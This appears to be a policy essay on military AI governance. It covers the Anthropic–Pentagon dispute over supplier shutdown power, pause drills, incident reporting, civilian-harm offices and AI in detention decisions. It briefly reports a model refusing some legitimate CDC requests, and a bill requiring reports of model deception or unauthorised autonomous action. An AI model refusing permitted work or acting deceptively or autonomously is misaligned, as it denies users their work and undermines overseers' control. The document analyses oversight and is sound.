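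The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said Anthropic's leaders told officials in a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. If that account is right, the concern was reasonable, because the brigade's officer did not have 30 seconds to ask a superior, let alone call a company.

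In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company challenged each designation in a different court, and so far the results conflict.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The court noted that Anthropic had provided evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see what users typed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. The two restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

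On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

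The second ruling did not overturn the first, because it concerned a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three earlier cases.

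The government's argument changed during the litigation. Courthouse News reported that in May the government was still accusing Anthropic of holding an "operational veto" through a "remote kill switch". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas was willing to set aside the kill switch at the May hearing, because the model would still be unpredictable. The government's lawyer said the main problem was trust, since Anthropic might add new restrictions later.

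A model can also fail to do a job without anyone switching it off. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Such a refusal during an operation could do as much damage as a remote shutdown. But testers can look for this reliability problem in any company's model, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings are opaque. The evidence against a remote switch is therefore strong, but it is harder to settle what a supplier might put in its next model.

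Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a broader argument for the Pentagon's position, saying that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to choose another supplier, which Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not show that a contractual restriction lets a supplier switch the system off.

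### The ban on supplier shutdowns

In June the White House tried to settle the matter for all suppliers with memorandum NSPM-11. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" AI that US forces depend on, or to make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

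The rule covers what a supplier is able to do, so a promise never to use a switch would not be enough. This makes the rule hard to meet for a model that runs on the supplier's own servers, since whoever operates a server can turn it off. The Pentagon would need to run the model on machines it controls or keep a substitute ready. It is less clear whether a model breaks the rule if its training makes it refuse certain tasks but the supplier has no control over it after delivery.

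There are good arguments for giving a supplier some power to stop its product. It sees problems from many customers, so it may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in a model. It is also outside the chain of command, so it could object when every officer has a reason to keep quiet. But it would not know what a given unit was doing when it stopped the model. Shutting down a model to prevent one bad strike could blind a base under attack, and the executive who gave the order would not answer for any resulting deaths under military law. A remote switch would also be an obvious target for hackers.

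On balance, a supplier should not be able to switch off a system in the middle of an operation. It should be able to refuse a sale, set contractual limits before delivery and warn the customer about faults. S. 4656 would require suppliers of the most capable models to report poisoned training data within 72 hours of discovering it. The brigade could receive 720 recommendations in that time, so a supplier with serious evidence should call the Pentagon much sooner. The Pentagon should have someone on duty with the power to pause the software.

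NSPM-11 makes the person who can pause a system more important but does not say who that is. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says fielded systems must be "controllable", which NSPM-11 defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If a supplier cannot intervene and no officer has a working way to pause the system, it may be reliably available but out of control.

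### Drills that show a pause works

A useful shutdown drill starts during an ordinary watch on a training copy of the system, with a simulated munition in flight, two approved strikes waiting and a target list already at the artillery unit. Without warning, an instructor gives the most junior analyst evidence of a serious fault. Observers then time how long it takes to stop everything the software set in motion, including at the artillery unit. A demonstration in which an engineer simply switches the system off proves very little.

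The instructor should make some drills difficult by disconnecting the main radio, removing the commander or starting the problem during a change of watch. In one version, a senior officer could pressure the cell to restart before it has met the stated conditions. In another, an impostor without the right code could order a pause.

Results should include the slow aborts as well as the average. If aborts take 40 seconds on average but one in ten takes 55, one in ten would fail from 1,500 metres, which the munition flies in 50 seconds. The brigade could then set 1,800 metres as the last point for a final check of the area, because the munition takes 60 seconds to fly that far.

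The brigade would need 59 successful aborts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that aborts fail less than 5 per cent of the time. A crew could attempt that many in a few days with a simulator, but it should also fly some unarmed munitions, because a simulator may not reproduce a weak radio signal in a wooded valley. Pausing the whole cell takes longer to practise, so the brigade will have fewer results and should draw weaker conclusions from them.

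After the software stops, the drill should continue with the cell working by hand for at least four hours, long enough to reveal missing maps, forgotten skills and analysts who quietly turn the software back on. For a defensive system, crews can practise on one launcher at a time while the others protect the base. The drill ends with the restart, when observers check that the officer resumes only the functions named in the order and that no cancelled strike has returned to the queue.

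## Passing doubts up the chain and reporting incidents

A junior analyst in a shutdown drill starts with clear evidence of a fault, but on a real watch is more likely to have only a suspicion, for example because a launcher looks slightly too short. U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 would require procedures for escalating such doubts, but it does not specify who reviews them, how soon the reviewer must answer, or what happens to the strike in the meantime.

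### What the procedure has to settle

The last of these matters most, because if a strike goes ahead unless somebody objects, a reviewer who misses the call has in effect approved it. In the invented brigade, the officer holds the strike until an answer arrives and drops it if none arrives by the deadline. When a launcher is about to fire, there is no time to wait, so the officer decides alone and reports the doubt afterwards, unless civilian harm is expected. The order reserves those cases for the brigade commander.

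| Trigger | Invented example | Who receives it | Answer due | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting sources | The drone image shows a launcher, but the second sensor shows a lorry | Senior intelligence officer on duty | 30 minutes | No strike; the drone keeps watching |
| Data of unknown origin | Coordinates arrive in a file with no source | Intelligence officer who manages the data | 1 hour | The cell treats the data as missing |
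| Recent model update | The new version labels an old image differently | Software test team | 2 hours | No strike on that object; analysts use raw images |
| Expected civilian harm above the threshold, which is zero | A family is living beside the launcher | Brigade commander or named deputy, with a legal adviser | 30 minutes | No strike |
| Behaviour outside the approved limits | The software moves a drone by itself | Brigade commander and a safety officer at a higher headquarters | 15 minutes | The watch officer pauses the software |

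The order requires images to be no more than five minutes old, so the officer needs a new image after a 20-minute review, even if the reviewer found nothing wrong with the old one.

The person raising a doubt should describe what they saw, such as "heat source, but no rails visible", because "probably a launcher" might mean 55 per cent to an operations officer and 90 per cent to an intelligence analyst. A 2022 Pentagon plan directed the Joint Staff to standardise the words that operations officers and intelligence analysts use for levels of certainty. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found that the resulting work might not fully meet the plan's intent, though the Joint Staff disagreed.

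### Twelve reviews a day

If the watch officers escalate 5 per cent of the brigade's 240 daily recommendations, reviewers receive 12 cases a day. At 20 minutes each, these take four hours. If each report takes the officers three minutes to write, 12 reports take 36 minutes, in which they could handle six ordinary cases.

Cases can queue even when they add up to only four hours of work a day, because doubts do not arrive on a schedule. If a single reviewer is on duty at all hours and cases arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of ρS/[2(1 − ρ)], where S is the length of a review and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 12 cases a day, the reviewer is busy a sixth of the time and the average wait is two minutes. If a bad update makes officers escalate 20 per cent of recommendations, the number of cases quadruples and the average wait rises to 20 minutes.

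Few brigades could spare a reviewer around the clock. If the only qualified person has two hours a day, they can review six of the day's twelve cases, and the other six get no answer. Officers will soon learn to escalate only their most doubtful cases. In practice, they then escalate the most doubtful 2.5 per cent of recommendations instead of 5 per cent, although no commander has ordered the change. Headquarters would see fewer doubts in the log and might conclude that the software had improved.

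The commander should make this choice openly. A reviewer with two hours a day can support 120 recommendations at the original escalation rate of 5 per cent, so the brigade could halve the volume or train a second reviewer. Dividing cases among several people, as the table does, also helps, provided that one tired officer does not end up reviewing them all. But escalation will not catch every error. About 14 recommendations a day are bad, so even if all 12 escalated cases were among them, the officers would have to catch at least two without help.

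### Second reviewers and flags

The article in The Cove offers unofficial draft procedures for Australian units to test. Its "second pair of eyes" rule would require a second approval for strikes that have high expected civilian harm or that a partner's tool recommends. Each unit would specify the second approver's rank and role and the longest delay they may add.

A second reviewer adds more if they judge independently of the first. If two officers each miss 10 per cent of bad recommendations, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent will get past both. If the second officer just accepts the first one's decision, the figure stays at 10 per cent. The second officer should therefore see the original evidence before learning what the first decided, although a good decoy may still fool them both.

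The article also proposes flagging a recommendation when its data is of unknown origin or came from a partner, or when the model has changed recently. The flag changes what the unit must record and can trigger a review afterwards, but it doesn't stop the strike. Letting the strike proceed is sensible in a coalition, where partners may supply most of the data and a hard stop would halt the cell. It is too lenient for data of unknown origin, which the brigade's officers may not count as evidence.

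The flag could also be overused. After an update, it would appear on all 240 daily recommendations, and officers would probably stop noticing it. A more specific warning, such as "new version, untested on fuel lorries", would be harder to ignore. The article separately suggests that Australia define when a model update requires a new legal review, which would take some of the burden off the watch officer.

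Under the article's last proposal, units would send their records of AI-derived strikes to the formation above them, which would look for patterns. A brigade that mislabels one ambulance may blame bad luck, but a division that receives the same report from four brigades in a week has good reason to suspect the software.

### A US repository for failures and near misses

An army-wide reporting system could reveal patterns that no single division would see. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. In a near miss, an analyst might stop a strike on a farm lorry at the last minute.

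The House bill includes a similar provision, for a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI problems across the department, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, Pentagon and contractor staff could report any event in which AI causes or "could foreseeably cause" unintended harm, works outside its approved guardrails, or performs materially worse. That definition is broad enough to include the farm lorry case.

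Neither scheme is law. On 23 July senators withdrew a motion to take up their committee's bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and it is unclear whether December's compromise text keeps either scheme.

### What contractors would have to report

S. 4656 instead puts reporting duties on companies. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign attempts to gain access, a compromised supply chain or poisoned data. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's defence bill, sets the same seven-day limit for telling Congress about reports from large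 AI contractors.

These duties would be of limited help to the invented brigade. A narrow model that only recognises launchers may not count as a frontier model, so its supplier might not have to report anything. The list of reportable incidents also leaves out mistaken strikes. A supplier could report repeated misidentification as behaviour that poses a significant risk to the department's operations or personnel, but the bill's wording does not mention risk to civilians. The defence secretary could add other kinds of incident, but the bill sets no deadline for contractors to report them.

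The report also may not reach the units using the model. It goes to the under secretary for research and engineering, and the secretary must pass it to several offices that handle contracts, technology and cyber security. The secretary may add the units as recipients but doesn't have to. The Pentagon should have to warn every affected unit on the day it receives a serious report, even if the details follow later.

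### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

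The United States set up a national reporting system in response. NASA has run it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, then publishes what others can learn from them. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report, but one report can reveal a problem nobody knew about.

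Much of this could work for classified operations. A body outside the chain of command could employ people with security clearances. Leniency for honest mistakes is also possible, because US military safety investigators can already promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak freely. Separate investigators handle discipline. The promise of confidentiality should not cover suspected crimes.

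Anonymity is harder to provide because the brigade has two watch officers, and the date and hour of a near miss identify the person on duty even if the report omits the name. Protection therefore has to come from a firm rule against punishing honest reports.

Publication also needs a different form, because a public list of what fools the software would help an enemy. The full report could stay secret while every unit using the same version received a short warning, such as "version 4.2 mislabels ambulances in low light". The warning's classification would need to be low enough for a sergeant at the screen to read it.

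Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, but a watch officer who approves a strike on a mislabelled lorry may never learn of the mistake. The repository would therefore need records of cancelled strikes and refused recommendations and, above all, evidence of what the munitions hit.

### The offices that receive reports of civilian harm

Residents, doctors and monitoring groups are often the first to know that a strike hit the wrong people. US law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to report suspected cases, and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. From 2022 the Pentagon built a wider programme around these duties, with staff in its regional commands. Some of these staff acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes, a role close to that of an independent reviewer.

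That programme had a little under 200 people before the cuts of 2025 and around two dozen when the war with Iran began, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had said it needed at least nine of its 16 staff for this work, but it was left with one.

The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) draws on an unreleased Pentagon report showing that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. The department also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the database had been on track for first use that October, and that it was needed for three of the nine purposes the centre has by law.

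The effects were soon visible. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, the monitoring group Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon referred Airwars to the nine-person centre. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Some of those reports may be wrong, but Central Command is unlikely to find out which ones with only one investigation under way.

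Official counts are hard to judge for the same reason. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, excluding deaths from strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). ProPublica attributes all 153 to the air campaign in Yemen, where Airwars tracked reports of at least 224.

The programme had weaknesses before the cuts. The inspector general found that the programme's steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which tasks until December 2024, and that many parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people. The Army's leadership called the programme redundant. But when Hegseth polled the top commanders in early 2025, none chose to eliminate it, and Central Command warned that cuts would make target misidentification more likely. Democratic senators later asked whether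 the cuts had contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, but nobody has established that they did.

AI has taken over some of the remaining work. In an Army exercise, the centre's prototype assistant cut the time to assess the civilian environment by 97 per cent, according to The Intercept. That figure measures only speed, and an assistant that summarises existing data is a poor substitute for a person who can take a call from the village.

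Part of the programme may return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed 70 full-time posts, with staff in every regional command. At the end of August the Pentagon was still exploring a partial restoration, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). In September the United States had no delegation at a NATO headquarters meeting of a civilian protection group it had co-founded, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

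In its May report, the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended a plan to make sure the department complied with the law. The under secretary's office disagreed that a plan was needed. The Senate committee's defence bill would require a progress report on the civilian-harm policy, which would at least give Congress a reason to keep asking about the policy.

### Rank, fear and the right to refuse

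People who are afraid to contact an office won't report to it, even if it is well staffed. Wes Bryant, the special operations veteran, was the centre's chief of civilian harm assessments. The Pentagon forced him out after he blew the whistle on the dismantling of the programme, according to The Intercept. Current and former officials would speak to ProPublica only anonymously because they feared retaliation. A captain who reads about this may reasonably wonder what would happen to someone of lower rank who spoke up.

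The US Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals against service members who report suspected lawbreaking, or a specific danger to public safety, to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. It protects those who refuse an order less clearly. Service members must disobey a plainly unlawful order, but they can be punished for refusing an order that a court later finds lawful. Doubts about a blurred image rarely make an order plainly unlawful, so refusing because of them is risky.

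The brigade commander can remove much of the risk by making the authority to refuse part of the officer's job, as the written order already does. An officer who rejects a strike for lack of evidence is then using that authority, not disobeying anyone. A superior who disagrees can take over the decision and sign for it, with the officer's doubt on record.

Analysts need a similar guarantee and a way to raise doubts when their boss is the problem. An analyst whose watch officer dismisses a warning should be able to call the safety officer at the higher headquarters, who has no part in the analyst's performance review. In discussions within the cell, the most junior person should speak first, because few people will contradict a colonel who has just said the target is obviously a launcher.

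An officer can abuse this protection by escalating every case to avoid blame, which fills the queue and delays people with better reasons to ask. The commander should treat this as a training problem first, because punishing the officer will discourage others from escalating when they should.

Commanders will find it hardest to keep their promise when a doubt turns out to be wrong, as when the launcher that an officer spared fires on the river crossing that night. They should judge the doubt by whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. An army can check whether they do by comparing the later promotions of officers who escalated often with those of officers who seldom did. One brigade has too few officers for the comparison to mean much, so a higher headquarters would have to make it.

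## AI in decisions to detain

People detained by mistake are usually the best placed to report the error. Unlike someone killed in a mistaken strike, a farmer detained because software confused him with a militant can protest. But his protest is of little use unless an official has told him why he was detained and someone with the power to release him is listening.

A decision to detain usually leaves more time for checks than a decision to strike. Soldiers can hold someone at a checkpoint for an hour while an analyst compares photographs, and an official can reverse a mistaken detention the next morning. But if nobody is required to review the case, the mistake can last for months.

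U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 names detention among the decisions that need accountable human judgment, but it might not require the five elements for detention. The elements apply only to uses designated as high-consequence, and detention is not on the list of uses the defence secretary must designate. The secretary could add it under a general category for software whose failure risks a "substantial violation of law or policy". If the secretary does not, a face-recognition system used only at foreign checkpoints might not need a named decision-maker.

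### Whom forces may hold, and who decides

In a war between states, captured members of the enemy's armed forces become prisoners of war under the Third Geneva Convention. The capturing state may hold them until active hostilities end. It does not have to show that any individual prisoner is dangerous, because soldiers who went home could fight again. If there is doubt about whether a captured fighter qualifies as a prisoner of war, a "competent tribunal" decides. These tribunals work in or near the combat zone and settle only the person's status, according to *Internment in Armed Conflict* (2014) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors the treatment of detainees in wars.

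Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a state may intern a civilian on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary", and in occupied territory only for "imperative reasons of security". *The internment of protected persons and the Fourth Geneva Convention* (Orkin, 2024) explains that less severe measures, such as requiring the person to report to the police, must also be inadequate. The state must reconsider each internment quickly and then every six months, and must release the person once the reasons for it no longer exist. The Convention's drafters rejected a proposal to require an individual decision at the outset, because a state might urgently need to hold many people. An international tribunal has since interpreted the Convention as requiring grounds for interning each person, and several military manuals contain the same interpretation.

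Civilians get these reviews because the threat they pose is much less certain than that of an enemy soldier. Forces often detain them on the basis of intelligence, which can include a watchlist match or a threat score, and the review tests whether that intelligence is reliable.

Most armed conflicts today are non-international, meaning that a state is fighting an armed group or armed groups are fighting each other. Nobody has prisoner-of-war status in these conflicts, and the treaties that govern them do not set grounds for internment or a review procedure. The ICRC recommends "imperative security reasons" as the minimum standard for internment everywhere, but this guidance is not binding.

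Human rights law also forbids arbitrary detention. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires that anyone held on a criminal charge promptly see a judge or another authorised "officer". *Algorithmic Detention and International Human Rights Law* (2021) raises the question of whether an algorithm alone could be that officer. In *Outsourcing humanity*, Hackett and Comninos (2025) give the ICRC's position that, under the law of armed conflict, humans must make legal determinations because the law places its obligations on them and on the states or armed groups they represent.

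Some armed forces separate the first decision to detain from its review. Wood (2024), a New Zealand officer who worked on detention reviews with British forces in Iraq, describes the British and New Zealand rules in *Procedures for internment review under the Fourth Geneva Convention*. In British doctrine, a Detention Authority makes the first decision and may belong to the chain of command. A separate Detention Review Authority must come from outside the operational chain and have a different legal adviser. In New Zealand's camps, the commander must also review each case every 28 days.

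### Where software enters

Software can affect a detention long before an official approves it. At a checkpoint, it can compare faces with a watchlist. It can also assign threat scores and translate the calls and messages that make someone look suspicious. At a detention review, it could summarise the file or predict how dangerous the person would be if released.

Software could track people's movements inside a camp so that fewer guards are needed. Hackett and Comninos warn that such a system would have to suit the people held there. Prisoners of war are not held as punishment and should be able to move freely within the camp, so a system designed for a high-security prison would be wrong for them.

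Officials can easily confuse what these tools show. A face match can indicate who someone is, but not whether that person is a threat.

### A correct match in Gaza

On 19 November 2023 the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha was trying to leave Gaza for Egypt with his family when Israeli soldiers told him to step out of a crowd at a checkpoint. He had shown no identification, but within half an hour they called him by his full name. In The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), three Israeli intelligence officials said that cameras had scanned his face and software had found him on a wanted list.

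The software had identified Abu Toha correctly, but the evidence for listing him was weak. The officials said that someone from his town had named him as a Hamas operative and that his file contained no specific intelligence explaining the connection. Abu Toha denies any link to Hamas. He said that Israeli forces beat and interrogated him for two days, and that soldiers called his interrogation a "mistake" when they released him. The army said at the time that it had intelligence about "interactions between several civilians and terror organizations". That intelligence may have included the accusation from his town.

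He was one of hundreds of Palestinians whom the programme picked out. The army first used the programme, which relied on Google Photos and software from the Israeli company Corsight, to look for Israeli hostages. One officer said it had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants, but there are no public figures on how often this happened. An army spokesman would not discuss the system and said the military made "significant efforts to minimize harm to the uninvolved population".

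Emelie Andersin's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published by the Lieber Institute, points out that facial recognition is more likely to produce false matches when the light is poor or people are moving. It also argues that forcing displaced people through face scans may break the Fourth Geneva Convention's ban on coercing civilians to obtain information. That depends partly on whether a face counts as "information", which is unsettled.

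### Growing lists in the West Bank and Myanmar

The Israeli army reportedly uses language models to help find people to arrest in the West Bank. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and *The Guardian*, reports that the army was already using smaller models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations. Sources said these models also identified Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or used words that suggested "troublemaking". A much larger model was still in training in late 2024, on what one source said was 100 billion words of Arabic. The investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

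Translation into Hebrew gave commanders more power to choose whom to arrest. They could read intercepted material without knowing Arabic or waiting for the intelligence unit's language centres, and then pick suspects from lists that kept growing. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month," one source said. Several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be renewed and involves no charge or trial. The army did not answer specific questions but said any use of such tools went through "a rigorous process led by professionals" to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

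The sources worried more about the number of arrests than about the models' accuracy. Software can translate an angry phone call perfectly, but anger at an occupation is not an imperative reason of security. If commanders accept weak grounds for detention, better software will find more people who meet them.

It is less clear how much AI is involved in Myanmar, where the military is fighting many armed groups. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* describes a system at checkpoints and hotels that combines digital identity cards with face recognition. The military claimed that police arrested 1,657 "fugitives" whom the system had flagged between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. But sources told Frontier Myanmar, for its article *Electronic oppression*, that officials were in practice checking personal details by hand against a national database.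 ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* reports that the military has since put the system into operation, and links the military's surveillance to a rise in targeted arrests. The military's count does not show how many of those arrested were the people it was looking for, or why it wanted them.

### Ten thousand people at a checkpoint

Suppose 10,000 people pass through the invented brigade's checkpoint in a day, and 100 of them are on the watchlist. The face-recognition software flags 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

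| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The software is right about 98.9 per cent of the people who pass, but 99 of the 189 people it flags, or 52 per cent, are not on the list. As in the Patriot example, this happens because genuine cases are rare. If *p* is the share of people on the list, *d* the share of them that the software finds and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, the chance that a flag is correct is *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. Here that is 0.009 / 0.0189, or 48 per cent. On a road full of families fleeing the fighting, perhaps only ten people in 10,000 are on the list. The software would then flag nine people correctly and about 100 wrongly.

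A longer list makes this worse, because the software compares each face with more entries. If the brigade doubles the list without adding anyone who uses that road, the number of wrong flags roughly doubles, to nearly 200.

Abu Toha's case would count as one of the 90 correct flags. If half the entries on the list are based on an accusation alone, only 45 of the 189 flagged people have stronger evidence against them.

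A flag can still justify a second look. The ICRC notes that not every stop at a checkpoint amounts to internment, though the risk of arbitrary detention grows if the stop is prolonged. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare the photographs and read the list entry, 189 flags take 31.5 hours, or just under eight hours for four analysts. Checking fingerprints would be quicker where the list includes them. If the analysts confirmed 95 per cent of the correct flags and 2 per cent of the wrong ones, about 86 correct flags and two wrong ones would remain, and the brigade could let the others go that day.

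US police have had similar trouble with face matches. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports a November ruling in Kentucky that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police had jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the police department's policy allowed officers to use face matches only as leads. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026) describes another lawsuit, in which a woman who spent six months in jail after a false match alleges that police had no corroborating evidence.

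These rulings and lawsuits do not bind an army abroad, but the Kentucky case suggests that a written policy may not be enough. The brigade could set its system to produce a detention order only after an officer has entered evidence that did not come from the face match.

### Reasons a detainee can answer

A civilian internee has the right to challenge the decision to detain them, which is hard without knowing the reasons for it. Hackett and Comninos describe a "double black-box effect", in which the official may not understand how the software reached its recommendation and the army may withhold evidence to keep it secret. They conclude that a system that cannot give internees meaningful reasons is unlikely to comply with the law. They also cite the legal scholar Jelena Pejic, who argues that giving reasons may be part of humane treatment, because not knowing why one is detained causes acute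 distress.

A reason for detention is usable only if the detainee can dispute it with evidence. If he is told "You carried ammunition to a house near the bridge on 3 May", he can answer that he was in hospital that day, and someone can call the hospital. "The system rated you 87 out of 100" is not a usable reason, because it contains no claim about his actions that a witness could contradict.

Armies can fairly object that details of an allegation may expose an informant or show the enemy how they intercept calls. The official can often protect the source and still give the date, the place and the alleged act. If even that is too dangerous, the review board should see the full evidence and question the people who collected it. British doctrine gives internees the right to attend their review and have a representative help them, but not full legal representation. An internee who cannot see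 the evidence would benefit from a representative with the security clearance to see it.

### What the orders must contain

The first element in S. 4656, documented intent and limits, should cover who can go on the list as well as what the software may do. The brigade's order could require two independent sources for each entry and remove entries after 90 days unless someone renews them. The order could let the software send people to a second check but leave every decision to detain to a named officer. It should not set an arrest quota, because a quota of, say, 100 arrests a month fixes the number before the commander knows how many people pose a threat.

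That officer's training should cover the checkpoint arithmetic and include practice cases with lookalikes and mistranslated messages. The officer also needs access to the original photograph, the original recording, and an Arabic speaker who can listen to it.

Stopping the system is more complicated than in a strike, because switching off the software does not free anyone already detained. If the brigade learns on Friday that an update has been mismatching faces since Monday, it should pause the software and review the case of everyone it has detained since Monday because of a match. The final element, a way to raise doubts, has to be open to detainees as well as soldiers. If a detainee tells a guard "that is my brother's name", the guard should know whom to call.

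Three documents would put most of this in writing:

| Document | Who signs it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Detention order | The named detention officer, after legal advice | How soldiers confirmed the person's identity; whether the person is a prisoner of war, a security internee or a criminal suspect; for an internee, the specific threat, the evidence besides the software's output, and why a milder measure would not work; the software version; the date of the first review |
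| Review decision | A board from outside the capturing unit's chain of command, with its own legal adviser | The detainee's answer; what the board checked for itself; whether the threat still exists; an order for release or the date of the next review |
| Release order | The review board | The time by which the camp must free the person; a safe destination; the return of papers and money; corrections to every copy of the watchlist |

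The board needs the power to order a release, because a recommendation is easy to ignore. Wood recalls that commanders could be "distinctly frosty" when reviewers questioned their decisions.

Correcting the watchlist is as important as the release itself. If the old entry stays, the next camera will flag the person again, perhaps at a checkpoint run by an ally with its own copy of the list. Targeting staff may also use the list, so an uncorrected entry could get the person killed. The release order should also state whether the army is keeping the person's face scan and fingerprints, and why. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary* quotes the ICRC's view that any collection and processing of internees' biometric data must be proportionate to a legitimate purpose.

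### Whether software could make reviews fairer

The best case for using AI in detention reviews is that people have often done them badly. Early in the Iraq war, British forces held so many people that, according to Wood, they spent little time recording why they had detained each one, apart from where the person had been. Later inquiries found that reviews too often repeated the earlier facts and opinions and became little more than a "rubber-stamp". Software could apply the same criteria to every file, without the effects of fatigue or fear of offending a senior officer.

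Hackett and Comninos acknowledge this argument but reject the assumption that AI is inherently impartial, because a model trained on biased data can repeat and amplify the bias, and so make the same mistake consistently. The data behind a risk score may also hardly change during detention. If a man's score depends on whom he phoned before his capture, the score will be the same six months later.

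Suppose the brigade's camp holds ten people by mistake. If each review board catches half the remaining mistakes, about five of them remain after the first review and about one after the third. If every board relies on the same unchanged score, all ten could remain in the camp.

In 2019, the American legal scholar Ashley Deeks examined the problems with such tools, which she expected armies to adopt. She warned of a "portability trap", in which software designed for one setting misleads people in another. American courts use algorithms that predict, partly from past convictions, whether a defendant will commit another crime. Prosecutors had to prove the charges behind those convictions, but an army's records of who was a "threat" have rarely been tested in that way. If an army labels everyone it has detained as a threat, a model trained on its records would learn from Abu Toha's two days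 in custody to flag people like him.

Deeks also considered the objection that an algorithm assesses people by what others with similar characteristics have done. She replied that the software may predict better than people do, and may recommend release. Officials would still make the decision and could consider factors outside the model, such as remorse. She added that judges also rely on their experience of earlier defendants, even when they say they consider only the person in front of them.

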